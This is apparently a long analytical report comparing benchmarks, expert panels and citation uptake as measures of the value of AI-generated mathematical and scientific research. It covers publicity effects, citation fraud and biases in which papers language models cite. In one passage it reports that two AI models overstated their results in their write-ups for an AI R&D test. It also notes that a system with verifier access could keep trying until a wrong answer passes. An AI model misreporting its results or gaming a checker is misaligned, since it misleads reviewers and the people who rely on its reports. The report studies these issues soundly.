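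Uptake may also be a distorted measure of value because scientists give more weight to an idea's probability than to its novelty. Bao and colleagues found that scientists in biology and medicine cared especially about probability, and suggest this is because failed experiments are expensive in those fields. That expense makes adoption a serious commitment, but it can also push adopters towards safe ideas. A surprising idea that would matter greatly if true may attract fewer adopters than a modest extension of what they already believe.

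The survey measured stated willingness, and the scientists risked nothing by giving a high rating, so their answers don't show how often they would commit money or months of work to an AI idea. If they had to pay for the experiments, they might drop some familiar ideas or become even more cautious about novel ones. Researchers could find out by following the same scientists for several years and recording which ideas they test.

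## Benchmarks and expert panels compared with uptake

It can take years to see whether other researchers use a result, whereas a benchmark or an expert panel can provide an assessment within days. Benchmarks used to contain only problems with known answers, so solving them showed nothing about significance. Some now use problems that nobody has solved, so solving one adds to human knowledge, and experts can judge in advance how much a solution would matter.

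### Scores on solved and unsolved problems

The research group Epoch AI runs benchmarks of both solved and unsolved problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains very hard questions with known answers, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierMath Erdős contains open Erdős problems, and a pre-release version of the same model solved 3% of them. The Erdős benchmark also requires a machine-checked proof within a fixed budget, which explains part of the gap. Still, a near-perfect score on questions with known answers doesn't show that a system can produce valuable new results. Such questions can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across the four FrontierMath tiers and removed another 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

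Companies' own announcements are a poor substitute for a benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises Tao's criticisms, from a 2026 lecture, that companies announce successes but not failures and often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature. Even a published success rate depends on which problems the company picks. OpenAI solved about 9% of the problems it attempted for its October release, whereas Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. A benchmark avoids this by fixing the problems before anyone attempts them.

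### Rating a problem before anyone solves it

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians propose them, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four ratings:

- **Moderately interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old and two or more independent teams have worked on it, but no large research programme gives it priority.
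- **Solid result:** a strong researcher would be happy to solve such problems regularly, though few people outside the subfield would engage with the solution.
- **Major advance:** a typical researcher in a field as broad as number theory would probably make time to understand the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it.

The top three ratings are partly forecasts of uptake, since they are based on who would take notice of a solution. The board makes these forecasts before anyone knows who will solve the problem, so a company's publicity can't influence them. But the board is judging the value of an answer and can't anticipate the method, and most of the uptake of OpenAI's unit distance proof was due to its method.

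A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody could find one for decades, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution, crediting three people and Claude.

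Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so this type of verifier can't check them. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. It retires solved problems and gives no percentage scores.

Some of the board's judgements have already changed. The first problem solved by AI was a "moderately interesting" one about hypergraphs, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved for Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from Google and Anthropic could also solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI removed the problem in July because it was not notable enough in hindsight, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath*. In March it had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution because a solution would not have been publishable by itself.

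Both removals may have been right. But if experts re-examine the problems AI has solved more closely than the ones still open, they will tend to downgrade AI's successes. An easy solution can also make a significant problem look minor.

Credit for a solution can also change. In August Epoch AI listed an algebra problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃ as solved by humans, because it was not clear that AI had contributed the core ideas. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and suggested counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. Relabeling can therefore increase the number of problems counted as "solved by AI" without any new mathematics.

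### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean.

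| Who attempted the conjectures | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, under the standard rules | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, under the standard rules | 0 each |
| GPT-6 Astra, including extra attempts with larger budgets | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

AI's success rate on the FrontierMath Erdős problems could be anywhere from 0% to about 25%, depending on the budget and the systems involved. Five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 25% figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and includes many solutions from OpenAI's October release.

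The budget rule excludes one of the most interesting results. In 1931 Erdős considered sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) have this property. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this during the standard run by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. Adamczewski and Bloom think this was probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem. But the disproof cost $405, which was over the budget, so it counts as a failure in the official score. That is fair when comparing models, but it means the score doesn't reflect the theorem's value.

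Requiring a formal proof could also hide important results. OpenAI's written proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that a formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses. A model that had the same idea on a $300 budget might well have scored zero, even though mathematicians have taken up this proof more visibly than almost any other AI result.

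Bloom's list can still help people decide what to read. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, mathematicians could immediately see which ones settled a problem that a specialist had called important two months earlier. No uptake measure can show this on the day of release. The list reflects one person's taste, though. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, one of Bloom's favourite topics.

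The board members look beyond whether a model solves a problem. In a commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom asks whether the methods behind a solution lead to solutions of other problems, and says that the solution's true importance may take "years or decades" to become evident. Litt adds that, for many of the problems, one can tell only by looking back at the solution whether a model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing power.

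### What referees found in AI proofs

The First Proof project asks experts to read AI proofs. Its first batch, in February 2026, had ten questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but whose answers they had not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) acknowledges that many were too minor to publish by themselves. The organisers did not grade the AI answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia.

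*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal test in June. The organisers ran four systems on ten new problems and gave the anonymised proofs to 30 specialists. Two or three specialists read each proof, and the editors then gave it one of four verdicts: "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". The first two counted as passes.

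| System | Proofs that passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. ProofCouncil lost its tenth attempt to a technical fault, and Momus's developers reported faults that corrupted parts of its run.

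The First Proof referees mostly agreed on whether a proof should pass. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later collected the proofs from ProofCouncil, UCLA and OpenAI that the referees had unanimously judged either seriously flawed or free of serious flaws. It found 13 flawed proofs, the same number that failed in total from those three systems, so it seems that no referee would have passed any of them. By contrast, the NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Whether a proof is correct is a narrower question than whether a paper deserves a place at a conference. The First Proof referees also met in person and could ask each other for clarification, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

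The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well AI systems would do on it. Two systems solved problem 6 essentially flawlessly, although Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the research behind it. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth about a third of his working time for two weeks.

The referees' reports contain much that is missing from the pass marks. For example, ProofCouncil's answers to problems 2 and 5 each count as one pass, but they differed in originality. Problem 2 was a variation on Richard Schwartz's theorem about paper Möbius bands, and ProofCouncil's answer followed Schwartz's published paper line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected it at once, but First Proof's rules gave any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor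 revisions". On problem 5, about an equation with random forcing, ProofCouncil found a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

The third batch, in October, tested five systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and the open-weight system Humanize none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). First Proof (2026) puts the computing cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because the problems and the marking changed.

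One change was that a wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank answer scored zero. If a correct proof gains one point and a wrong one loses one, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Siege submitted five proofs, three correct, and left the other five problems blank. Journals that receive many AI-generated proofs might benefit from a similar penalty, because a wrong proof takes up referees' time whether or not they reject it.

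First Proof measures whether AI systems can do research-level work. It can't show whether they produce significant results, because the contributors had already solved every problem.

### Competent work that experts reject

Panels have also judged complete papers written by AI. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by a new version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that one scored high enough for acceptance and that the team withdrew it as planned. Reviewers therefore judged the paper, but later researchers have no ordinary publication of it to cite. Also in 2025, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, an AI system from the company Intology. Citations to such papers need careful reading, because an author may cite one only as an example of AI-written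 research.

A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs could pass research that experts consider poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for example, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. These researchers knew the questions better than any outside referee, though they may have favoured their own approach. Two studies are too few to estimate how often agents complete the engineering but produce poor research.

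A benchmark can reveal problems that an expert panel might miss. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Measuring the gain exposed the overstatement, which could have misled a referee who read only the write-ups.

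### Can AI judges replace panels?

Experts' time is scarce, so it would help if AI systems could do some of the judging. They are already useful for finding errors. *Pseudo-Formalization* tested a method in which a model rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one. With GPT-5.5, the method found about 16 (66%) of the 24 errors that First Proof's referees had identified. It also raised about five false alarms, and 77% of its objections matched a real error. Liu reports that a newer system, OSVerify, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in 11 OpenAI preprints.

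AI judges are much worse at choosing which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick one AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two others scored near it. So models that are better at solving problems don't seem to be better at judging proposals.

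The test covers short proposals in one field, so AI judges may do better with finished theorems. Until somebody tests this, AI judges' ratings of significance need human checks. For example, Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems compiled that ranking. For now, a sensible arrangement would be for AI judges to look for errors first and for people to decide which surviving results matter.

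### How institutions ration expert attention

First Proof's second batch gives a rough idea of how much expert time human panels take. Thirty experts met for two days to judge 39 proofs, or about 1.5 expert-days per proof. Those proofs were at most 12 pages long, and longer papers would take more time, so panels can't keep pace with releases as large as OpenAI's in October.

Conferences face the same problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI makes it easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee explains that each author may submit at most five papers and that each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are also public and carry the authors' names. The video makes it harder for authors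 to submit a paper they don't understand. But a limit per author doesn't limit the total, and STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as each of the two previous editions received.

Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has proposed a similar limit for hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would have to choose their most important results. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they know the work well. A committee can also read three papers properly, whereas it would be tempted to count citations if it had thirty.

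### Speed, cost and independence

Once somebody has built a benchmark, using it is clearly faster and cheaper than waiting for uptake. A proof checker can mark an answer as soon as a system submits it, and a standard FrontierMath Erdős run costs about $20,000 in computing. First Proof published its second-batch results nine days after testing ended, but the organisers had spent months preparing the problems and recruiting referees. Measuring uptake costs the observer almost nothing, because the main expense falls on the people who spend weeks or years using the result. Mathematicians followed up the unit distance proof within days, but most results will take far longer to attract further work.

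Each measure also leaves out many results. A benchmark can't score a theorem that answers a question it doesn't include. An expert panel can judge almost any result, though only a few at a time. Uptake isn't formally limited to particular subjects or methods, but it provides little information about papers nobody has read.

None of the three is automatically independent of AI companies. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 questions in the original FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI has access to all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI owns Open Problems, but only OpenAI has bought access to its verifiers. Access to a verifier shouldn't help anyone fake a Hadamard matrix, but it could help when the verifier accepts strong numerical evidence instead of proof, because a system could keep trying until it found a wrong answer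 that passed. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but doesn't pay its editors with them, and its referees don't know which system wrote which proof. Early uptake can also depend on the producer, as when OpenAI brought its unit distance proof to the experts who then developed it.

Panels are probably the best of the three at recognising known results, provided that the experts look for them. First Proof's referees found proofs that used ideas from Schwartz's paper and from earlier work by Dan Turetsky without crediting them. But Gupta and Pruthi found that ordinary reviewers can miss borrowed ideas. People who build benchmarks of open problems try to exclude known results in advance, but they can exclude only those that their literature search finds. Citations rarely show that a result is old.

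FrontierMath Erdős is hard to game directly because every proof must pass Lean's strict comparator check. Published solutions will eventually enter models' training data, so Epoch AI plans to exclude those problems when comparing later models. Fluent writing can hide a gap in a proof from a panel, and First Proof's referees complained of proofs that covered routine steps in detail but skipped the hardest ones. A producer can raise its own citation count much more easily than it can persuade outsiders to do follow-up work.

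| | Benchmark | Expert panel | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Hours or days once the benchmark exists | Days or weeks once experts are available | Days for a few famous results, usually years |
| **Cost** | Computing, plus experts' time to choose problems | About 1.5 expert-days for a short proof | Little for the observer, a lot for the people who use the result |
| **Coverage** | Only listed problems with checkable answers | Almost any result, but few at a time | Any type of result, but only if people read it |
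| **Independence from the producer** | Good if outsiders choose the problems and run the tests | Good if referees are anonymous to the company and don't know who wrote the proof | Weak at first if the producer recruits the readers |
| **Detecting known results** | Fair, through a literature search beforehand | Good if specialists search for sources, unreliable otherwise | Poor |
| **Ease of gaming** | Hard with formal proofs, easier with numerical checks or leaked answers | Moderate, because polished writing can hide gaps | Easy for citations, harder for independent follow-up work |

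## Publicity, citation manipulation and citations made by machines

A citation count can rise for reasons that have little to do with a result's value. Publicity can attract citations from readers who would otherwise have cited something else. People can buy or fabricate citations. AI systems can choose references for the authors who use them. Each of these distorts the count differently, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

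### Does publicity raise citations?

Papers that get more attention on social media also tend to get more citations, but this may be because good papers attract both. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) found that machine learning papers shared by one popular Twitter account had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for similar papers. For a second account, the medians were 31 and 12. The people who run these accounts choose what to share, so they may be good at spotting papers that others would have cited anyway.

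Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides which papers are promoted. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024), 11 scientists with large Twitter followings each tweeted about articles from one journal in their field. A coordinator repeatedly picked five new articles at random, and the scientist tweeted about one, leaving the other four as controls. This produced 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. In the five journals with download data, readers downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted articles had slightly more citations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

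Branch and colleagues also review four earlier trials. Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues followed another trial for four and a half years in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (2025). *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a trial called #TweetTheJournal.

| Trial | Promotion | Follow-up | Citations of promoted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
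| *International Journal of Public Health* | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 2 years | 4.1 against 3.7, not significant |
| European cardiology journals | One tweet and a day of free access | 2.5 years | 12% more, disputed |
| Thoracic surgery journals | Tweets from 13 accounts | 1 year | Rise of 3.1 against 0.7, disputed |
| *Cephalalgia* | Press releases, graphics and several platforms | 2 years | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
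| Branch and colleagues | One tweet by a scientist | 3 years | 7% to 12% more, not significant |
| Schmidt and colleagues | One tweet by the publisher | 4.5 years | 12.8 against 16.5, not significant |
| #TweetTheJournal | Twitter/X posts | 1 year | Median of 1 in both groups |

Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Citation counts vary far more than the cardiology analysis's model assumed, and allowing for this makes the result non-significant. An outside reanalysis of the thoracic surgery trial found no benefit, although the trial's authors stand by their result. The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing, had already complained of serious omissions in the trial's report.

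The trials also tested different interventions. The *Cephalalgia* campaign was much more intensive than a single tweet, and the cardiology journals made promoted articles free to read for 24 hours, which could have raised citations by itself. Schmidt and colleagues add that the cardiology trial used articles already selected for their relevance. Promotion may work better for articles with a ready audience, but the selection can't explain a difference between the two groups if it came before randomisation.

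Most of the trials were also too small to detect a modest effect. In the neurosurgical trial that Schmidt and colleagues followed, citation counts varied so much between articles that a difference of less than about five citations, or roughly a third of the average, would not have been significant. The promoted articles did slightly worse, which is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a small one. The trial doesn't establish Schmidt and colleagues' suggestion that citations depend mainly on a study's intrinsic scientific value, because a single tweet may be too weak to matter. In the trial by Branch and colleagues, each tweet led to an average of 18 clicks on the article. A 12% gain was about 1.4 citations, which would have required roughly one extra citation for every 13 clicks.

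### When publicity reaches more of the right readers

Publicity seems to raise citations. A press release from UCSD (1991) describes a study by the sociologist David Phillips of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Those that *The New York Times* covered in 1979 received 73% more citations in the first year than comparable articles in the same issues, and they stayed ahead in each of the next nine years. Reporters might have picked the most important articles, but Phillips could check this because, during a three-month strike in 1978, the newspaper printed an edition for the record without selling it to the public. From the articles it chose during the strike, he concluded that selection alone didn't explain the advantage. Three months is a short period, so this is good evidence that coverage matters but weaker evidence of how much.

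Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found a similar effect in the daily announcements of new preprints on arXiv. The order depends on when authors submit, and some time their submissions to appear first. Astrophysics papers listed first had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down. For papers that seemed to have been listed first by accident, the advantage was 44%. The 44% figure is the better estimate of the effect of visibility, because it leaves out most of the authors who were promoting themselves.

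Onder, Schweitzer and colleagues estimated in *Twitter and citations* that at least one tweet raises an economics paper's citations by 16% to 25%. Because the tweets weren't randomised, they used Twitter activity about columns on VoxEU, a site for economists, to isolate differences in attention that should be unrelated to a paper's quality. If those differences are related to quality, the estimate is unreliable.

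These findings are compatible with the weak results for single tweets. A preprint listing reaches people who are looking for new work in their own specialty, and newspaper coverage in 1979 reached a large number of doctors. When a large AI company announces a result, the publicity is probably closer to these cases than to a tweet that gets 18 clicks, so the tweet trials are only weak evidence that company announcements don't inflate citation counts.

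The trials promoted articles that journals had already accepted, whereas a company can announce a proof before any outside expert has read it. Early papers may then cite the announcement as news, and those citations can attract more through cumulative advantage, even if later readers find the result routine.

Under the 2013 citation formula, a paper with fitness λ = 1 eventually collects 52 citations. If publicity raised that total by 73%, to about 89, the paper would overtake an unpublicised paper with λ = 1.3, which collects 80, but would remain far below one with λ = 2, which collects 192. Publicity on this scale could easily reverse the citation ranking of two papers that differ moderately in fitness, but not of two that differ very widely.

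A company that releases hundreds of papers at once could measure the effect of publicity on uptake by choosing at random which papers to publicise. It would have to give up some control over its announcements, and would presumably want to exempt its most famous results. Observers can't run this test, because a company normally publicises the results it thinks are best.

### Bought and fabricated citations

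Unlike publicity, manipulated citations may not bring a paper any real readers. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012), in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, showed that six fake documents were enough to add 774 citations to 129 papers in Google Scholar, a search engine that counts citations automatically. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, examined about 1.6 million researcher profiles for signs of fraud, found a service that sells citations, and bought 50 of them for a fictional author. Their survey of staff at leading universities confirmed that Google Scholar is widely used to evaluate scientists, so researchers can gain from inflating their citation counts.

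Generative AI makes citing papers easier to produce. Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, became suspicious of publications related to their own cybersecurity work. They identified clusters of papers with little technical content, repetitive structure and authors whose identities they couldn't verify. A recurring set of names cited one another in these papers. To test the checks on ResearchGate, a site for sharing research, they then uploaded a fake AI-written paper. It stayed publicly available and helped to inflate citation metrics. The study doesn't show how common such clusters are.

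The h-index was one of the metrics affected. It is the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Ten papers that all cite one another have nine citations each, so an author of all ten has an h-index of 9 even if nobody outside the group has read them. Removing citations from within the group reduces the index to zero, so this pattern is fairly easy to detect once somebody has identified the group.

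Detection is harder when the groups are large or the links are less regular. People founding a new field also cite one another heavily, so a dense network of mutual citations doesn't prove fraud. A citation ring could score 100% on Hao and colleagues' measure of engagement. An investigator has to look at the papers' contents and authors as well as the citation pattern.

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship of them. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill articles over the past 20 years, and notes that the mills often cite their own products. It describes software trained to screen cancer papers for likely mill products. Such software can identify papers to investigate, but it does not prove that they are fraudulent.

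GitHub stars have the same weakness. Investors and programmers often treat the number of stars users give a software project as a sign of adoption. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, looked for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at nearly the same time. They identified about six million suspected fake stars from 2019 to 2024, with a sharp rise in 2024. Most promoted short-lived projects that spread malware or stole information, but AI projects were prominent among the rest. The fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months. Users can give a star with a single click, so records of which programs depend on a project are a better measure of adoption.

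### Which papers language models cite

Machine uptake, meaning citation or reuse by AI systems, can occur without fraud. An author may ask a language model for relevant literature and accept its suggestions in good faith. If the model tends to suggest certain papers, their citation counts will rise without any new human judgement of their value.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest, without a search tool, as many references as each paper contained. Only about 43% of its 274,951 suggestions matched a record in the study's database. More than 60% of the matched suggestions were among the most cited 1% of papers in their field and year, over twice the share for the papers' real references.

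One explanation is that a model recalls famous papers best, so the suggestions that turn out to exist tend to be famous. Algaba and colleagues partly tested this by comparing the matched suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most cited real references. The suggestions still had more citations and were about as relevant to the subject. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's suggestions from memory are strongly skewed toward highly cited papers, but authors who use a search tool may see a very different selection.

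In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues removed the influence of memory and fame as far as they could. They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

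If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. Instead, each model's 12 most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2%, and they were largely the same papers whichever company had built the model. The models tended to choose papers about core methods over papers about applications. In the model that Alemohammad and colleagues tested, rewording the abstracts hardly changed which papers were chosen, and when an abstract was moved to a different record, its popularity moved too. Even the best mixture of models kept more than half of the excess concentration, so using several models instead of one doesn't solve the problem.

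Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the 120 sets of papers. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choices from those sets. The equivalent share for the models ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts selected papers without writing reviews, but the models' citations were just as concentrated when the models also only selected papers.

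The comparison involved eight experts, but it is weaker than that number suggests because one of them did 41 of the 53 sets. Alemohammad and colleagues report the same pattern without that person, but this leaves only 12 sets. The experts' choices were also so inconsistent that preferences measured in one half of the data had almost no correlation with those in the other. If some papers were more useful than others, careful readers should have agreed at least a little on which ones. The experiment is good evidence that models share a preference that these experts lacked, but it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken.

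### A literature filling up with AI-written papers

Alemohammad and colleagues then repeated the exercise for eleven more rounds with eight of the models, four from OpenAI and four from Google. They left out Anthropic's models, which did not reliably keep to the ten-citation limit. After each round, a model's 120 new papers were added to the collection it could cite from, so each collection grew from 120 papers to 1,440. The papers shown each time were still chosen at random, so being cited did not make a paper more likely to be shown.

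By the last round, a model that saw one of the original human papers cited it 63% of the time on average, up from 33% at the start. But each set of 30 papers contained only two or three human ones, and the human papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%. That was still nearly twice their 8.3% share of the collection.

Competition explains part of the rise. Other human papers were the strongest competition for the ten places, and a human paper was up against fewer of them as the collection grew. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues compared how the same paper fared in sets from the same round that happened to contain different numbers of human papers. For the model with the clearest effect, each additional human paper in the set reduced a paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points.

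The models agreed much less about the AI-written papers than about the human ones. After correction for noise, the correlation between models' citation rates was 0.68 for the human papers and 0.20 for the AI-written ones. If machine citations in real research behave similarly, a citation from one AI system will do little to predict whether another would cite the same AI-generated result. The models' preference for human papers could also reflect the papers' quality, because the AI-written papers were short and reported no new experiments.

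### Why Asta spread its citations more evenly

Data from a working research tool seem to show the opposite. Asta, from the research institute Ai2, searches a large database of papers and writes reports with references. In *Making AI citations count with Asta*, Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) compared its citations from mid-March to September 2025 with those in human papers published over the same period. The 1% of papers that Asta cited most received 10.4% of its citations, compared with 23.2% for the 1% that human authors cited most.

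In November 2026, Ai2 corrected these figures, which were originally 9.2% and 30.6%. The original comparison included far more human citations than Asta citations, so many papers had only one citation from Asta, which made Asta's citations look more evenly spread than they were. The corrected analysis uses an equal number of citations from each source and still shows a clear gap, but it covers only papers whose full text Asta can search. Without that restriction, the gap is smaller, at 11.7% against 18.7%.

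The three studies differ in where the references came from and what they were compared with:

| Study | Where the model found papers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues | Its own memory | References in the original papers | Suggestions much more highly cited |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | 30 papers supplied at random | Random choices and experts | Citations more concentrated |
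| Atmakuri and colleagues | A search of a large database | Human citations from the same months | Citations less concentrated |

A system can be more selective than chance and still spread its citations more evenly than human authors do, because human citations are extremely concentrated. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that people routinely cite a few foundational papers regardless of their exact topic, while Asta cites a paper only when it is relevant to the question.

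The number of references a model can include probably matters too. Asta's logs contain about 44 citations per query. In early tests without the ten-citation limit, Alemohammad and colleagues' models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. When a model can cite nearly every relevant paper, there is little room for selective citation. Asta's users also asked about many subjects, which spreads the citations, whereas the experiment covered just one.

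Ai2's comparison ranks papers by the citations they received during those months, not by their earlier fame, so it doesn't directly test whether Asta favours famous papers. The five papers Asta cited most were all well-known studies of language processing. On present evidence, the effect of machine citations varies so much by tool and task that one can't correct a citation count by assuming a single bias.

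### A surge of citations from formulaic papers

Peter Degen's team saw how machine-assisted research can unintentionally inflate a citation record. A 2017 paper by the group on a statistical method for projecting disease rates suddenly began to collect citations. According to *Paper mill or paper mine?*, the team's preprint about the case, the citing papers used the Global Burden of Disease database, a public collection of health estimates, and many of their authors worked in China.

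To look for signs of mass production, the team checked the full text of 713 papers for the software versions they reported, shared code and declarations of AI use, and compared figures in 180 of them. It concluded that no single paper mill was responsible. Many of the papers seemed to come from independent authors using shared resources, possibly including commercial software that combines AI writing tools with ready-made analyses of public health data. More than 99% of the authors had not published their code, so the team couldn't tell who had used which program.

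The pattern extends beyond one database. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* identified nine health datasets for which the number of publications rose well above the earlier trend and the papers showed signs of following a template. These datasets yielded about 23,000 papers in 2025, roughly twice the number expected from the trend. For several of them, including the Global Burden of Disease, the rise began in 2023, soon after capable language models became widely available. The timing is consistent with AI playing a role but doesn't prove it.

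Citations to the 2017 paper may well be accurate, since authors who use its method ought to cite it. Many of the citing papers probably depend on the method, and real people put their names to them. But if a ready-made program chose the method, hundreds of citations may reflect one decision by whoever built the program. These citations show that the method is convenient for producing papers, which is a kind of adoption, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone learns anything useful about disease from those papers.

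### Why human uptake is hard to isolate

A bibliography doesn't show whether the author has relied on a paper for years or accepted it from an AI assistant just before submission. Most authors probably fall between these extremes. For example, they may ask a model for ten papers, read three and cite five, including at least two they haven't read.

The effect of AI assistants on citation counts depends on how they choose what to cite. Suppose people would give a significant result 30 citations and a minor one 10. If assistants add 20 to each because both match the topic, the totals become 50 and 30, and the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.7. If assistants follow existing counts, they might add 30 and 10, which keeps the ratio at 3. The totals of 60 and 20 would then look like stronger evidence, even though no more people have judged either result.

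Comparing papers that show signs of AI writing with papers that don't can't cleanly separate the two kinds of uptake. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, estimated AI use from the style of abstracts. For reference texts, they took 7,200 abstracts from 2020 and 2021 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into notes, then write a new abstract from the notes. They found that signs of AI use were linked to how authors had cited earlier. AI users' references may therefore differ because of habits they already had. The style of an abstract also can't show whether a person or AI chose the references, since an author can use AI to find papers without using it to write.

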